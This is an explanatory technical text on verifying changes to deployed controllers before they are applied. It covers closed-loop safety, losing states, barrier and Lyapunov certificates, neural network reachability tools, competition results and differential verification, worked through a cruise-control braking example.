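# Checking a change to a deployed controller before it is applied, and limiting its effect

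## What has to be checked when a controller changes

A controller is a rule or program that takes measurements of a system and chooses the system's next action. For example, a thermostat reads the room temperature and switches the heating on or off. A car's adaptive cruise control reads the car's speed and the gap to the car ahead, then sets the throttle and the brakes. Engineers call the system under control the plant, whether it is a room, a car or a chemical reactor. In machine learning, a controller is usually called a "policy".

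A controller and its plant form a closed loop, because each one's output is the other's input. When a car brakes, its sensors register a new speed and a new gap to the vehicle ahead, and the controller's next action depends on those measurements. A small difference in one action therefore changes the measurements behind every later action. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that safety is a property of the closed loop and is undefined without a controller. The plant matters as much as the controller. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, describes a fleet of robots that open vials. The same learned controller can behave differently from robot to robot because of fingertip wear, camera placement or motor firmware, so the release record for an update lists firmware, hardware revisions and calibration along with the network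 weights.

Suppose now that a controller is already in service (the current controller) and somebody proposes a change to it. The controller that would result is the candidate. An engineer might retune a gain, which is the number that sets how strongly the controller reacts to a given error, or add a rule for a special case. A learning algorithm might retrain the weights of a neural network, the thousands or millions of numbers that fix its output. *SafeLink-Agent* (2026), which deals with controllers that choose video quality over Starlink satellite links, has a compact notation for all of these:

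$$C_{v+1} = C_v \oplus p$$

Here $C_v$ is the current controller, $p$ is the patch and $\oplus$ means applying it. A candidate must pass an acceptance test before it replaces the current controller. This test has to evaluate the patched controller $C_{v+1}$ in a loop with the plant, because that is what will run. Inspecting $p$ is not enough, although the notation draws attention to it and it is short and easy to read.

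### Stable, safe, better, preserved

An engineer who says a candidate controller "works" may mean any of four things. The closed loop may be stable, meaning that it returns to its target after a disturbance and stays there. It may be safe, meaning that it never enters forbidden states, such as a collision. The candidate may score better than the current controller on some measure. Or it may preserve what the current controller did, so that tasks that used to succeed still succeed. Evidence for one of these does not establish another, though people often present it as if it did.

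Stability and safety need separate checks, because a controller can have one without the other. *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines a stable plant as one whose state converges to the target from any starting point, and it sketches a loop that converges but leaves the safe region on the way. For example, a cruise control might aim for a gap of 10 m, start from 40 m, and have so little damping that it overshoots by half of its initial 30 m error before settling at 10 m. That loop is stable on paper, but the overshoot takes the gap to minus 5 m, which means the car hits the one in front. Conversely, a cruise control whose gap keeps drifting between 20 m and 80 m avoids a collision but is not stable, because the gap never settles.

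Performance can improve while safety worsens, because a performance score is usually an average, and an average can rise while the worst case gets worse. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, measured performance, safety and forgetting separately. They trained simulated robots to run below a speed limit and every so often removed or restored a limb. On a many-legged "ant", one of their own learning methods earned the highest reward of the seven they compared and forgot almost nothing when an earlier condition came back. It also had the worst safety record, with a score of about 11,200 for speed-limit violations, against about 310 for the safest method. On a two-legged "cheetah", they tested constrained policy optimisation, a standard method for learning under safety limits. It reduced the violation score from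 an ordinary learner's 7,400 to about 500, but its normalised forgetting was 0.59, against 0.24 for the ordinary learner. Reward and safety conflict partly because of the experiment's design, since these robots earn reward for speed and the limit is on speed. There is no equally obvious reason for the safer learner to forget more.

A candidate controller can also perform better overall but lose a skill. The robot system in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) fine-tunes each candidate from the same base network, using all the data its designers have kept, and a new candidate may lack a skill that an earlier update had added. Overall task success would not show the loss, because fallback routines can finish the job after the candidate fails. The designers therefore test each skill separately and keep the current controller if the candidate fails any requirement.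 The choice of score also matters. *Physical AI* points out that a robot can succeed at more of its tasks and still do worse in deployment if recovering from the remaining failures takes more time or more human help.

A change that preserves a controller's existing behavior also preserves its flaws. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) warn that a gain over an unsafe baseline is not enough. Their survey describes how researchers check that a candidate update to a robot executes correctly, fixes the problem it was meant to fix, and preserves earlier successes. An update can pass all three checks without having been shown to be safe, and Zhou and colleagues treat permission to operate physically as a separate decision.

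### Braking five metres late

A car closes on a slower one at $v = 20$ m/s, meaning that the gap shrinks by 20 m every second. It can brake at $b = 5$ m/s², and the car ahead holds its speed. Full braking needs $v/b = 4$ seconds to bring the closing speed to zero. The average closing speed over those 4 seconds is 10 m/s, so the gap shrinks by

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{400}{10} = 40 \text{ m}.$$

The current controller starts full braking at 45 m and ends up 5 m behind the other car. A learning algorithm then proposes to start at 35 m. Perhaps drivers disliked the early braking, and in the training data the later start gave a smoother ride and no collisions. The data could contain no collisions because 35 m is enough for any closing speed up to $\sqrt{2 \cdot 5 \cdot 35} \approx 18.7$ m/s, and there may be no faster approach in the data.

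Suppose the candidate runs at 20 m/s, and a check ten times a second tests whether the gap will still be positive a tenth of a second later. The candidate passes at 40 m, at 36 m, when braking starts at 35 m, and at every step for the next 2.4 seconds. The check first fails with about 0.6 m left, less than a tenth of a second before impact. The cars collide at roughly 7 m/s, or 25 km/h.

| Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Distance needed to brake (m) | Margin (m) |
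|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 20.0 | 40 | +5 |
| 40 | 20.0 | 40 | 0 |
| 35 (braking starts) | 20.0 | 40 | −5 |
| 20 | 15.8 | 25 | −5 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 10 | −5 |
| 0 (impact) | 7.1 | 5 | −5 |

Under full braking, the gap and the distance needed to stop shrink at the same rate, so the gap stays 5 m too short. The collision became certain as soon as the gap fell below 40 m, a quarter of a second before the candidate started to brake. Every action it took after that was the best available.

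A state such as "38 m away, closing at 20 m/s" is a losing state, which means that failure has not happened yet but no action can prevent it. In this example, the losing states are those with $0 < g < w^2/(2b)$, where $g$ is the gap and $w$ is the closing speed. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) derives the same boundary for a robot approaching a wall and uses the older name, inevitable collision states. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) works with the complementary set, the viability kernel, which contains every state from which some controller can avoid failure forever. A system that leaves the kernel fails within finite time. The paper also explains why the ten-times-a-second check is inadequate: a system can avoid failure at each step and still reach a state from which failure is unavoidable.

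*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally analyzes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars. The safe distance in these rules also allows for reaction time. The paper proves that starting short of that distance by any amount can lead to a collision.

Comparing the two controllers action by action would not have helped much, because on this approach they issue the same commands above 45 m and below 35 m. They differ only in the 10 m band between, which the car would cross in half a second at its initial closing speed. To see that this difference is fatal, someone has to either run the candidate and the car forward together or work out the losing states in advance and reject any candidate that can enter one. Proof methods do the latter, using reachable sets (all the states the loop can enter) or certificates (mathematical objects whose existence proves the property).

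### How an acceptance test goes wrong

An acceptance test makes a false acceptance when it passes a candidate that lacks the required property, and a false rejection when it rejects one that has it. The step-by-step gap check falsely accepts the 35 m rule at every step but the last. A test that required braking from 60 m would falsely reject the current controller. A test is sound if it never falsely accepts and complete if it never falsely rejects. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a test that rejects everything is sound.

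For most real plants, nobody can compute the losing states exactly, so engineers approximate them and choose the direction in which to err. *Safety Verification and Control for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections* (2016) errs in both directions, using an inflated version and a shrunken version of the true set of bad states. If some sequence of inputs avoids the inflated set, it also avoids the true one, so the method can reliably conclude that safe inputs exist. If no inputs avoid even the shrunken set, none avoid the true one, so it can reliably conclude that no safe inputs exist. Cases in between stay undecided, and a cautious operator rejects them.

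Caution of this kind can prolong a danger, because falsely rejecting a candidate that would have repaired a dangerous fault leaves that fault in the current controller. Zhou and colleagues note that false acceptance and harm are different events. A bad candidate may never meet the state in which it fails, or a simpler fallback controller may take over in time. Harm can also occur earlier, during the trials of a candidate that the test later rejects.

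A proof covers every case its model allows, while testing covers only the cases that were run. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three aims for such testing: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A search that finds no failure proves nothing by itself, but with random sampling it can support a bound on the failure probability. If $N$ independent runs under service conditions all succeed, then with 95% confidence the failure probability per run is below about $3/N$, so 300 clean runs give a bound of 1%. A reader needs both numbers, because the 1% describes the controller and the 95% describes the test. This method is impractical for very rare failures. Hobbs and colleagues cite a commercial aviation threshold of one event in a billion flight hours, which would take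 about three billion clean flight hours to support in this way.

Every check relies on a model, on data, or on both, so a controller that passes can still be unsafe if the model or data is wrong. In the cruise control example, the car needs a gap of 50 m on a wet road with $b = 4$ m/s², and the current controller, which was provably safe under the original assumptions, also crashes. The car ahead may also brake instead of holding its speed. If the rear car travels at 30 m/s, the car ahead travels at 10 m/s, and both can brake at 5 m/s², this raises the gap the rear car needs from 40 m to 80 m, even if it reacts instantly.

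A case study in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) depends on the same assumption. It limits the rear car's speed to $\sqrt{v_f^2 + 2K(d - S)}$, where $v_f$ is the front car's speed, $K$ the size of the braking limit, $d$ the gap and $S$ the distance to keep. With the study's values ($v_f$ = 50 km/h, $K$ = 6 m/s² and $S$ = 10 m), a gap of 50 m allows about 93 km/h. If the front car holds 50 km/h, as the study assumes, the true limit is near 129 km/h and the formula rejects many safe states. If the front car may brake as hard as the rear one, the formula is exactly right. Whether a test is too strict therefore depends partly on how the real system behaves, which algebra alone cannot establish. Hobbs and colleagues make the general point that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it. Recorded data has a similar limitation,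 since recordings with no approach faster than 18.7 m/s cannot reveal what is wrong with the 35 m rule.

Checking matters more when a controller learns, because retraining can change its behaviour in states nobody meant to affect. An engineer who adds a rule for wet roads can list the states in which it applies, and the candidate's output stays the same in every other state. Retraining a neural network produces no such list, because each weight affects the output in many states. An adjustment that repairs braking in the wet can therefore shift behaviour on a dry motorway, where nobody thought to test because no change was intended. Coursey and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated robot arm that had to work beside a coffee mug without tipping it. Safety violations under constrained policy optimisation jumped when the task switched from a faucet to a button, although the rule about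 the mug stayed the same. They jumped again when the button task was repeated, which suggests that training on other tasks in between had undone what the arm had learned about the mug. One of the team's own methods avoided the jumps but completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for constrained policy optimisation.

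## Proving that a candidate controller is safe

Retraining can change what a controller does in states that nobody thought to test. A proof can cover those states too, because it deals with whole sets of states at once. It starts from a model $f$ of the plant, a set $X_0$ of possible starting states and a set $U$ of unsafe states. If $x_k$ is the state at the $k$-th decision and $C$ is the candidate controller, the closed loop follows

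$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, C(x_k)).$$

The candidate is safe if no sequence that starts in $X_0$ enters $U$. To prove this, engineers either propagate the whole set $X_0$ forward through time or look for a function of the state whose value rules out entering $U$.

### Pushing a set of states forward

The exact reachable set soon has too complicated a shape to store. Verification tools therefore enclose it in a simpler shape, such as a box, and push that forward instead. Writing $\hat R_k$ for the enclosure after $k$ steps, the tool needs

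$$\hat R_0 \supseteq X_0, \qquad \hat R_{k+1} \supseteq \{\, f(x, C(x)) : x \in \hat R_k \,\}.$$

If $\hat R_k$ contains no unsafe state for any $k$ up to $N$, the candidate is safe for $N$ steps. The enclosure is never too small, so its inaccuracy can cause only false rejections. The plant's state also changes between decisions, so a sound tool must enclose those intermediate states too.

Suppose the car that brakes at 5 m/s² from a gap of 45 m while closing at 20 m/s has imprecise sensors, so that the true gap lies between 44 and 46 m and the true closing speed between 19.5 and 20.5 m/s. In each second of braking, the gap shrinks by 2.5 m less than it would if the closing speed stayed constant for that second. The gap therefore lies between 26 and 29 m after one second, between 13 and 17 m after two, and between 5 and 10 m after three. By then the closing speed is at most 5.5 m/s, so the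 gap shrinks by at most another $5.5^2/10 \approx 3$ m. Even in the worst case, the car stops about 2 m short of the other car.

For the candidate that brakes at 35 m, with the same uncertainty, the calculation gives a gap between −5 and 0 m after three seconds. This rules out a proof of safety, and in this case every state in the range leads to a collision.

A calculation of this kind covers only the steps it has computed. That is enough for a braking manoeuvre, which ends, but a car that drives all day needs an argument that holds for any number of steps.

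### A boundary the car cannot cross

An invariant set is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once it is inside. A set $I$ proves safety for all time if it meets three conditions:

- every starting state is in $I$;
- if $x$ is in $I$, then $f(x, C(x))$ is in $I$;
- $I$ contains no unsafe state.

A barrier certificate expresses the same idea as a function $B$ of the state. $B$ must be at most zero on all starting states and above zero on all unsafe ones, and it must never increase as the system moves. In continuous time the last condition is $\nabla B(x) \cdot \dot x \le 0$, where $\dot x$ is the state's rate of change. The system cannot get from a starting state to an unsafe one, because $B$ would have to increase, so the certificate proves safety without anyone computing a trajectory.

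For the braking car, let $p$ be the gap, $v$ the closing speed and $b$ the braking limit. The natural invariant is the set of states that are not losing, where the gap is at least the braking distance. Call the difference the margin:

$$m = p - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The function $B = -m$ is the barrier. If the car accelerates at $u$, then $\dot p = -v$ and $\dot v = u$, so

$$\dot m = -v - \frac{vu}{b} = -v\left(1 + \frac{u}{b}\right).$$

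Full braking means $u = -b$, which makes $\dot m$ zero. This is why the late-braking car stayed 5 m short until impact. Anything gentler than full braking reduces the margin. A controller that could react at any instant might therefore drive on until the margin reached zero, which at 20 m/s happens at 40 m.

Real controllers decide at intervals. Suppose this one decides every $\Delta$ seconds and may accelerate at up to $a$ in between. By the next decision the closing speed may have risen to $v + a\Delta$, and the gap may have shrunk by $v\Delta + \tfrac12 a\Delta^2$. The car has to be inside the invariant set at that moment, so it may keep driving only while

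$$p - v\Delta - \tfrac12 a\Delta^2 \;\ge\; \frac{(v + a\Delta)^2}{2b}.$$

With $v = 20$, $b = 5$, $a = 2$ and $\Delta = 0.5$, the car can cover 10.25 m before its next decision. It is then closing at 21 m/s and needs $441/10 = 44.1$ m to brake, so the boundary is 54.35 m. Of the 14.35 m added to the original 40 m, 10.25 m is the distance covered before the decision and 4.1 m is the extra braking distance at the higher speed.

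The proof is by induction over decisions. If the inequality holds, any acceleration between $-b$ and $a$ keeps the margin non-negative until the next decision, because accelerating at $a$ is the worst case. If the inequality fails, the controller brakes fully and the margin does not change. The margin therefore stays non-negative if it starts that way.

This result shows that the current controller's rule of braking at 45 m is unsafe with half a second between decisions. The controller could measure 45.1 m, hold its speed, and not measure again until 35.1 m, when a collision is already certain. With a tenth of a second between decisions, the boundary drops to 42.81 m, so the 45 m rule passes at this speed. An update that slows the control software can therefore invalidate a safety proof even if the braking rule stays the same.

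The algebra is easy with two variables and constant braking. For larger plants, researchers often train a neural network to serve as the certificate, but the network is only a candidate until someone checks that it meets the conditions. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a set of such candidate certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Verification tools had to determine whether, over the whole bounded state space, each certificate excluded the forbidden states and the system could not leave the certified region. Three tools decided all 12 cases, finding six certificates valid and six invalid.

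### Showing that the system settles

Proving stability requires a different certificate, called a Lyapunov function. This function, $V$, behaves like stored energy. It is zero at the target $x^*$, positive everywhere else, and decreases as the system moves.

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ \dot V(x) < 0 \quad \text{for } x \ne x^*.$$

If these conditions hold throughout a region $\{V \le c\}$ that is closed and bounded, every trajectory that starts there converges to the target.

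Consider a cruise control that aims for a gap of 10 m. Let $e$ be the gap minus 10, and let the loop behave like a damped spring, $\ddot e = -ke - d\dot e$, with $k$ and $d$ positive. Take $V = \tfrac12 \dot e^2 + \tfrac12 k e^2$. Differentiating gives $\dot V = -d\,\dot e^2$, so the energy drains away whenever the gap is changing. (It pauses at moments when $\dot e = 0$, which falls short of the strict condition. The spring term sets the gap moving again unless $e$ is also zero, so the loop still settles.)

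The proof holds for any positive damping, including the weakly damped car that started at rest 40 m back and hit the vehicle in front. That car started with $e = 30$ and $V = 450k$. The region $V \le 450k$ includes gaps down to −20 m, so the Lyapunov proof, though correct, did not rule out a crash. Because $V$ never rises, each region $\{V \le c\}$ is also an invariant set. A car that starts at rest with a gap between 0 and 20 m has $V \le 50k$, which keeps $e$ between −10 and 10 and the gap at or above zero. For those starts, $V$ can be used to prove both that the car settles and that it does not crash.

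Verifiers can now check Lyapunov conditions for small neural controllers. One set of tests in the 2026 competition used a simulated drone flying in a vertical plane, with six state variables, and each test covered a ring-shaped region $c_1 < V < c_2$. Two tools decided all 80 tests, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12. No other tool proved any. The designers had replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them. This suits the verifiers, but the proofs apply to the network rather than to the original equations. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a technique that had already cut the leading tool's running time on neural Lyapunov functions by more than half.

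### Bounding a neural network's output

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes every sum $z$ through a fixed function. The most common is the ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A verifier has to bound the network's output over a whole set of inputs.

Interval arithmetic is the method that needs the least computation. It calculates a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, layer by layer. For example, a small network can compute $|x|$ as $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, with $x$ between −1 and 1. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 2 for the sum. The true maximum is 1 because the two neurons are never both active, but interval arithmetic misses this because it bounds each neuron separately.

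Linear relaxation keeps track of how each ReLU's output depends on the network's input. The verifier bounds each ReLU with one straight line above it and one below. If the ReLU's input $z$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, the upper line is $u(z - l)/(u - l)$. For example, when $x$ ranges from $-1$ to $1$, the upper lines for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ are $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$. They add up to 1 for every $x$, which is the exact maximum of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

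When the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem, which is called branch and bound. It either cuts the input region into pieces or picks a neuron and treats $z \ge 0$ and $z \le 0$ as separate cases. In each of those two cases, the neuron's ReLU is linear, so its relaxation is exact. The verifier drops every case whose bound proves the property and splits the others again. With $n$ undecided neurons there may be $2^n$ cases, so the running time can grow exponentially with $n$.

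To check a closed loop, the tool must repeat this analysis at every decision. It bounds the network's output over the current set of states, computes where the plant's equations take those states over one control period, and starts again from the resulting set. Any excess added to the set in one round carries into the next.

Bounding a controller's output separately from the state can make the computed range far too wide. Suppose a controller removes half of the remaining error at each step, so that $x_{k+1} = x_k - 0.5x_k$. An initial error of up to 1 m then falls to about a millimetre in ten steps. A tool that bounds the output separately computes a correction between −0.5 and 0.5 m and adds it to a state between −1 and 1 m, which gives a new range of −1.5 to 1.5 m. After ten steps the computed range is ±58 m, although the system has practically stopped moving. If the tool instead uses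 a linear bound that places the correction within 0.05 m of $-0.5x$, the computed range shrinks towards ±0.1 m.

Current tools therefore use set shapes that preserve the link between the state and the controller's output. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four of these tools. CROWN-Reach, for instance, combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant, which are polynomials in the starting state plus an error interval. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, shapes with curved sides. Each step still overestimates the set of reachable states, and over a long enough horizon the overestimate can become too large to show whether the controller is safe.

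### What the verifiers proved in 2025 and 2026

Two annual competitions give a fair picture of the field. VNN-COMP deals with networks in isolation, and each question is whether a given set of inputs can produce a wrong output. Its main track in 2026 had 3,373 such questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which had also won in 2025, decided 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second, deciding 3,108 with no penalties for wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

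Verification tools have improved greatly on older problems. One standard test uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first posed its 186 questions, the answers took between seconds and days, and some computations never finished. Three tools now answer every question within a limit of 116 seconds per question. Size alone no longer rules out a proof. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties posed for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though each property concerns small changes to a single picture.

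ARCH-COMP's category for neural-network control systems puts the network in a loop with a plant, which an acceptance test for a controller also needs to do. Its problems are much smaller, and no network has more than a thousand neurons. The table gives selected 2026 results from Sasaki and colleagues. "Unknown" means the tool stopped without a proof or a counterexample.

| Task | State variables | Horizon | Outcome |
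|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a slowing car | 6 | 5 s, 50 decisions | All four tools prove it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s, 30 decisions | CROWN-Reach 135 s, CORA 412 s; JuliaReach fails |
| Same robot, trained on sets of states | 4 | 6 s, 30 decisions | All four tools prove it, in 2.3 to 33 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 s, 20 decisions | CROWN-Reach 67 s, JuliaReach 825 s; CORA unknown |
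| Quadrotor reaching and holding a height | 12 | 5 s, 50 decisions | CORA 33 s, CROWN-Reach 3,466 s; JuliaReach unknown |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s, 500 decisions | CORA 227 s, for a reduced starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s, 40 decisions | No proof |

The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty. Two tools verified the quadrotor, which has twelve, although CROWN-Reach had to cut the starting set into 1,024 pieces. No tool has verified the full docking problem, which has only four. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the property being checked, a speed limit that loosens with distance and is therefore nonlinear. JuliaReach can prove it if the range of initial velocities is half as wide. The cart and pole problem is hard because the controller makes frequent decisions, and each of the 500 adds its own excess. CORA succeeded only after shrinking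 the starting range to 40% in each of four dimensions, which leaves under 3% of the original volume.

The robot's two rows compare networks of the same size on the same task. Training on whole sets of states instead of single points cut CORA's verification time from nearly seven minutes to about two seconds. A retrained candidate may therefore become much harder to verify without becoming any less safe.

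The 2025 and 2026 editions used the same 12 benchmarks and the same hardware, and the returning tools' verdicts hardly changed. JuliaReach became faster, taking 14 minutes instead of 40 for the double pendulum. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) had recorded speed-ups of up to tenfold in one year. Tools are getting quicker at problems they could already solve, but they still cannot handle large networks, wide starting sets and long runs of decisions in the closed loop. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) called it unrealistic to expect ever to verify every part of an autonomous system, because the work required typically grows exponentially with the system's size, and the recent closed-loop results do not contradict this.

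### When no proof comes out

Part of the difficulty is permanent. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with switches between modes, as when a car changes from following to emergency braking. Thomas Henzinger, Peter Kopke, Anuj Puri and Pravin Varaiya showed in 1995 that exact reachability is undecidable for hybrid systems in general, so no algorithm can correctly determine for every hybrid system whether the system can reach a given state.

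The usual argument that reachability is undecidable for hybrid systems uses a hybrid system to simulate a computer. *Real-Time Systems Modeling and Analysis* (Kamireddy, 2018) outlines the version that uses a two-counter machine, a minimal computer that can run any program. The system's continuous variables store the counters, its mode switches carry out the instructions, and it reaches a chosen state exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that decided reachability for every hybrid system would therefore also decide halting for every program, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

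According to *Weak Singular Hybrid Automata* (2013), reachability is decidable when every variable is a clock, but merely letting the clocks pause makes it undecidable. It becomes decidable again if a variable is reset whenever its rate changes. *Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models* (2020) explains that undecidability remains even for systems that must treat all sufficiently similar runs alike, so it does not depend on storing a counter with infinite precision, which no physical system can do.

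Undecidability still allows proofs about particular controllers, but it means that every sound tool will fail on some safe ones, so a failed proof is not evidence of danger. In the table, JuliaReach returned "unknown" for a quadrotor controller that CORA proved correct in 33 seconds, and CORA returned "unknown" for a double pendulum that two other tools verified. Certificates also fail on some safe controllers. A car that holds a steady 20 m/s at a gap of 52 m violates the 54.35 m rule but is safe, because the boundary is only 50 m without acceleration.

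A counterexample is much more informative, if someone has checked it. Three tools each took under seven seconds to refute the specification for a simulated aeroplane with 12 state variables, by producing a single run that left the safe region. After an "unknown" result, engineers can try a finer split or a smaller starting set, repair the candidate, or settle for statistical evidence from simulation.

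### What a finished proof leaves open

A proof holds only for the modelled plant. On the wet road where the 45 m rule failed, the boundary also rises, from 54.35 m to 65.4 m. The model includes timing and people as well. In ARCH-COMP, three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its specification when it updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, models the same controller as reacting continuously, and the controller then fails the specification. In an aircraft-avoidance task with an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA proved separation if the pilot always chooses the middle permitted acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst one.

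Cameras make the model still more questionable, because nobody can write down the set of images a camera might deliver. One VNN-COMP benchmark, for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, avoids this problem by putting an image-generating network in front of the controller. The verifier then works with four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variation in the scene. Nine tools decided all 60 of the benchmark's questions, and the answers cover the images the generator can produce.

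The proof also covers only the property as written. In the cruise-control task, the cars start 79 to 100 m apart, the car ahead receives a command to slow at 2 m/s², and the required distance must hold for five seconds. The proof takes only 0.1 seconds, but it does not cover hard braking by the car ahead or anything after the five seconds. In *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, van Wesel and Goodloe (2017) consider a correct formal specification often the hardest part of applying formal methods to large systems. Their example of a requirement that is hard to state formally is that a vehicle should "not behave erratically". A more precise wording may allow some of the behaviour that the vague one was meant to exclude.

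Finally, the verifier is itself software and can have bugs. The 2026 competition penalised NeuralSAT, which came fourth, for 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Rounding causes subtler errors, because most verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, which computers do not use. In a cruise-control benchmark with 50 questions, one tool received credit for 34 proofs and another for 17 counterexamples, so they must have received credit for opposite answers to at least one question. The rules allow this when a counterexample breaks the property only to within a tolerance of 0.0001. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Rounding hardly matters for a controller whose safety margin is far larger than the rounding error, but bugs in the verifier still do.

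### One network or every network a learner may produce

All the results above concern a network whose weights are fixed. A learning algorithm is a different object: it takes in data and returns a controller. Write $L(D)$ for the controller that the algorithm $L$ produces from data $D$. Verifying one candidate $C$ means proving

$$\text{for all } x_0 \in X_0: \quad \text{the loop with } C \text{ never enters } U.$$

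Verifying the learner means proving

$$\text{for all } D \text{ and all } x_0 \in X_0: \quad \text{the loop with } L(D) \text{ never enters } U.$$

The second statement covers everything the system might ever experience, which nobody can list beforehand. Van Wesel and Goodloe therefore conclude that conventional verification applies to a controller whose training ends before deployment, but that if the controller keeps learning in service, each update invalidates the earlier proof.

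One response is to verify every update, which takes little computation in the simplest case. Van Wesel and Goodloe discuss a learning gearbox that stores its decisions in a table, with one entry per combination of speed, engine revolutions and gear. An update changes one or a few entries, and a rule such as "never shift down in first gear" needs rechecking only for those. If the original table and every change obey the rule, it holds after any number of changes. This method works for rules about single actions but does not carry over directly to properties of whole trajectories, where two changes may be harmless separately and dangerous together. It also does not suit a neural network, because retraining gives no list of affected states and the verification tool generally has to start again. A quadrotor that learns once an hour could wait 33 seconds for each proof, but would barely have time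 for one that took 58 minutes.

Many learners, including the gearbox, explore by occasionally trying a random action to find out whether it works better. A proof about the action that the network rates highest does not cover these random actions.

The alternative is to prove something that holds whatever the learner produces. The 54.35 m argument does this. It assumes only that the controller chooses an acceleration between $-b$ and $a$ while the inequality holds and brakes fully otherwise. The argument therefore covers any network constrained by this rule, before or after any number of updates, and it covers random actions too. The drawback is that the rule has to allow for the worst possible controller, so it brakes as early for a careful controller as for a reckless one. Something other than the network also has to enforce the rule on the road.

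Some learning algorithms come with a proof that they converge, meaning that their estimates stop changing given enough data of the right kind. The proof does not depend on the particular data, so researchers need to do it only once. But it covers only the end result of learning, and places no limit on what the controllers that drive the car before then will do.

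## Showing that old behaviour is preserved

Before engineers can prove that a controller is safe, they have to write down what it must never do, which is often the hardest part of the work. When a controller is already in service, they can partly avoid this by using it as the specification and checking whether the candidate behaves the same way. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern et al., 2024) counts agreement with an older network among the properties that are comparatively easy to state formally. Since a candidate that never differs from the current controller has no use, engineers have to decide how large a difference to allow, and in which states.

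Write $C$ for the current controller and $C'$ for the candidate. They are ε-equivalent on a set $X$ of states if

$$\|C'(x) - C(x)\| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

### Bounding the difference between two networks

The obvious check, which is to bound each network's output separately and subtract, can greatly overestimate the difference between the networks because it ignores that both receive the same input. Suppose the current network computes $2\,\text{ReLU}(x)$, the candidate computes $2.1\,\text{ReLU}(x)$, and $x$ lies between 0 and 10. The current network's output lies between 0 and 20 and the candidate's between 0 and 21, so subtracting the bounds puts the difference anywhere from −20 to 21, although it is never more than 1.

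*ReluDiff* (2020) introduced differential verification, which carries a bound on the difference itself through both networks, layer by layer. Let $y$ be the values in one layer of the current network and $y + d$ the values in the same layer of the candidate. If the next layer has weights $W$ and offsets $b$ in the current network, and $W'$ and $b'$ in the candidate, the new difference is

$$W'(y + d) + b' - (Wy + b) = W'd + (W' - W)\,y + (b' - b).$$

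The term $W'd$ carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the rest comes from the changes to this layer's weights. In the example, $d$ is 0 and $W' - W$ is 0.1, so the difference lies between 0 and 1, and these bounds are exact. A ReLU never enlarges a difference. If its input is higher by $d$ in the candidate, its output is higher by an amount between 0 and $d$, whether or not the neuron is active.

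As a basic test, *ReluDiff* compares a network with an exact copy of itself. Because the two copies have the same inputs and weights, the bound on their difference stays at zero through every layer. Bounding each copy's output separately cannot show that they agree unless the output is constant.

*NeuroDiff* (2020) tightened the method by keeping the difference as a linear expression in the network's inputs at points where *ReluDiff* had resorted to plain ranges. *DiffRNN* (2020) extended the method to recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one input to the next. Teuber and colleagues then built VeryDiff, which tracks the difference with zonotopes, shapes that preserve the links between quantities depending on the same inputs. They tested it on aircraft collision-avoidance networks and pruned copies of them, which had some weights deleted to make them smaller. VeryDiff proved 150 pairs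 equivalent, against 121 for the general verifier α,β-CROWN, and was typically about 15 times as fast on problems that both solved. VeryDiff also completed 169 proofs of *NeuroDiff*'s own version of the property, against *NeuroDiff*'s 121. α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples in a set of handwriting networks, 110 to VeryDiff's 62.

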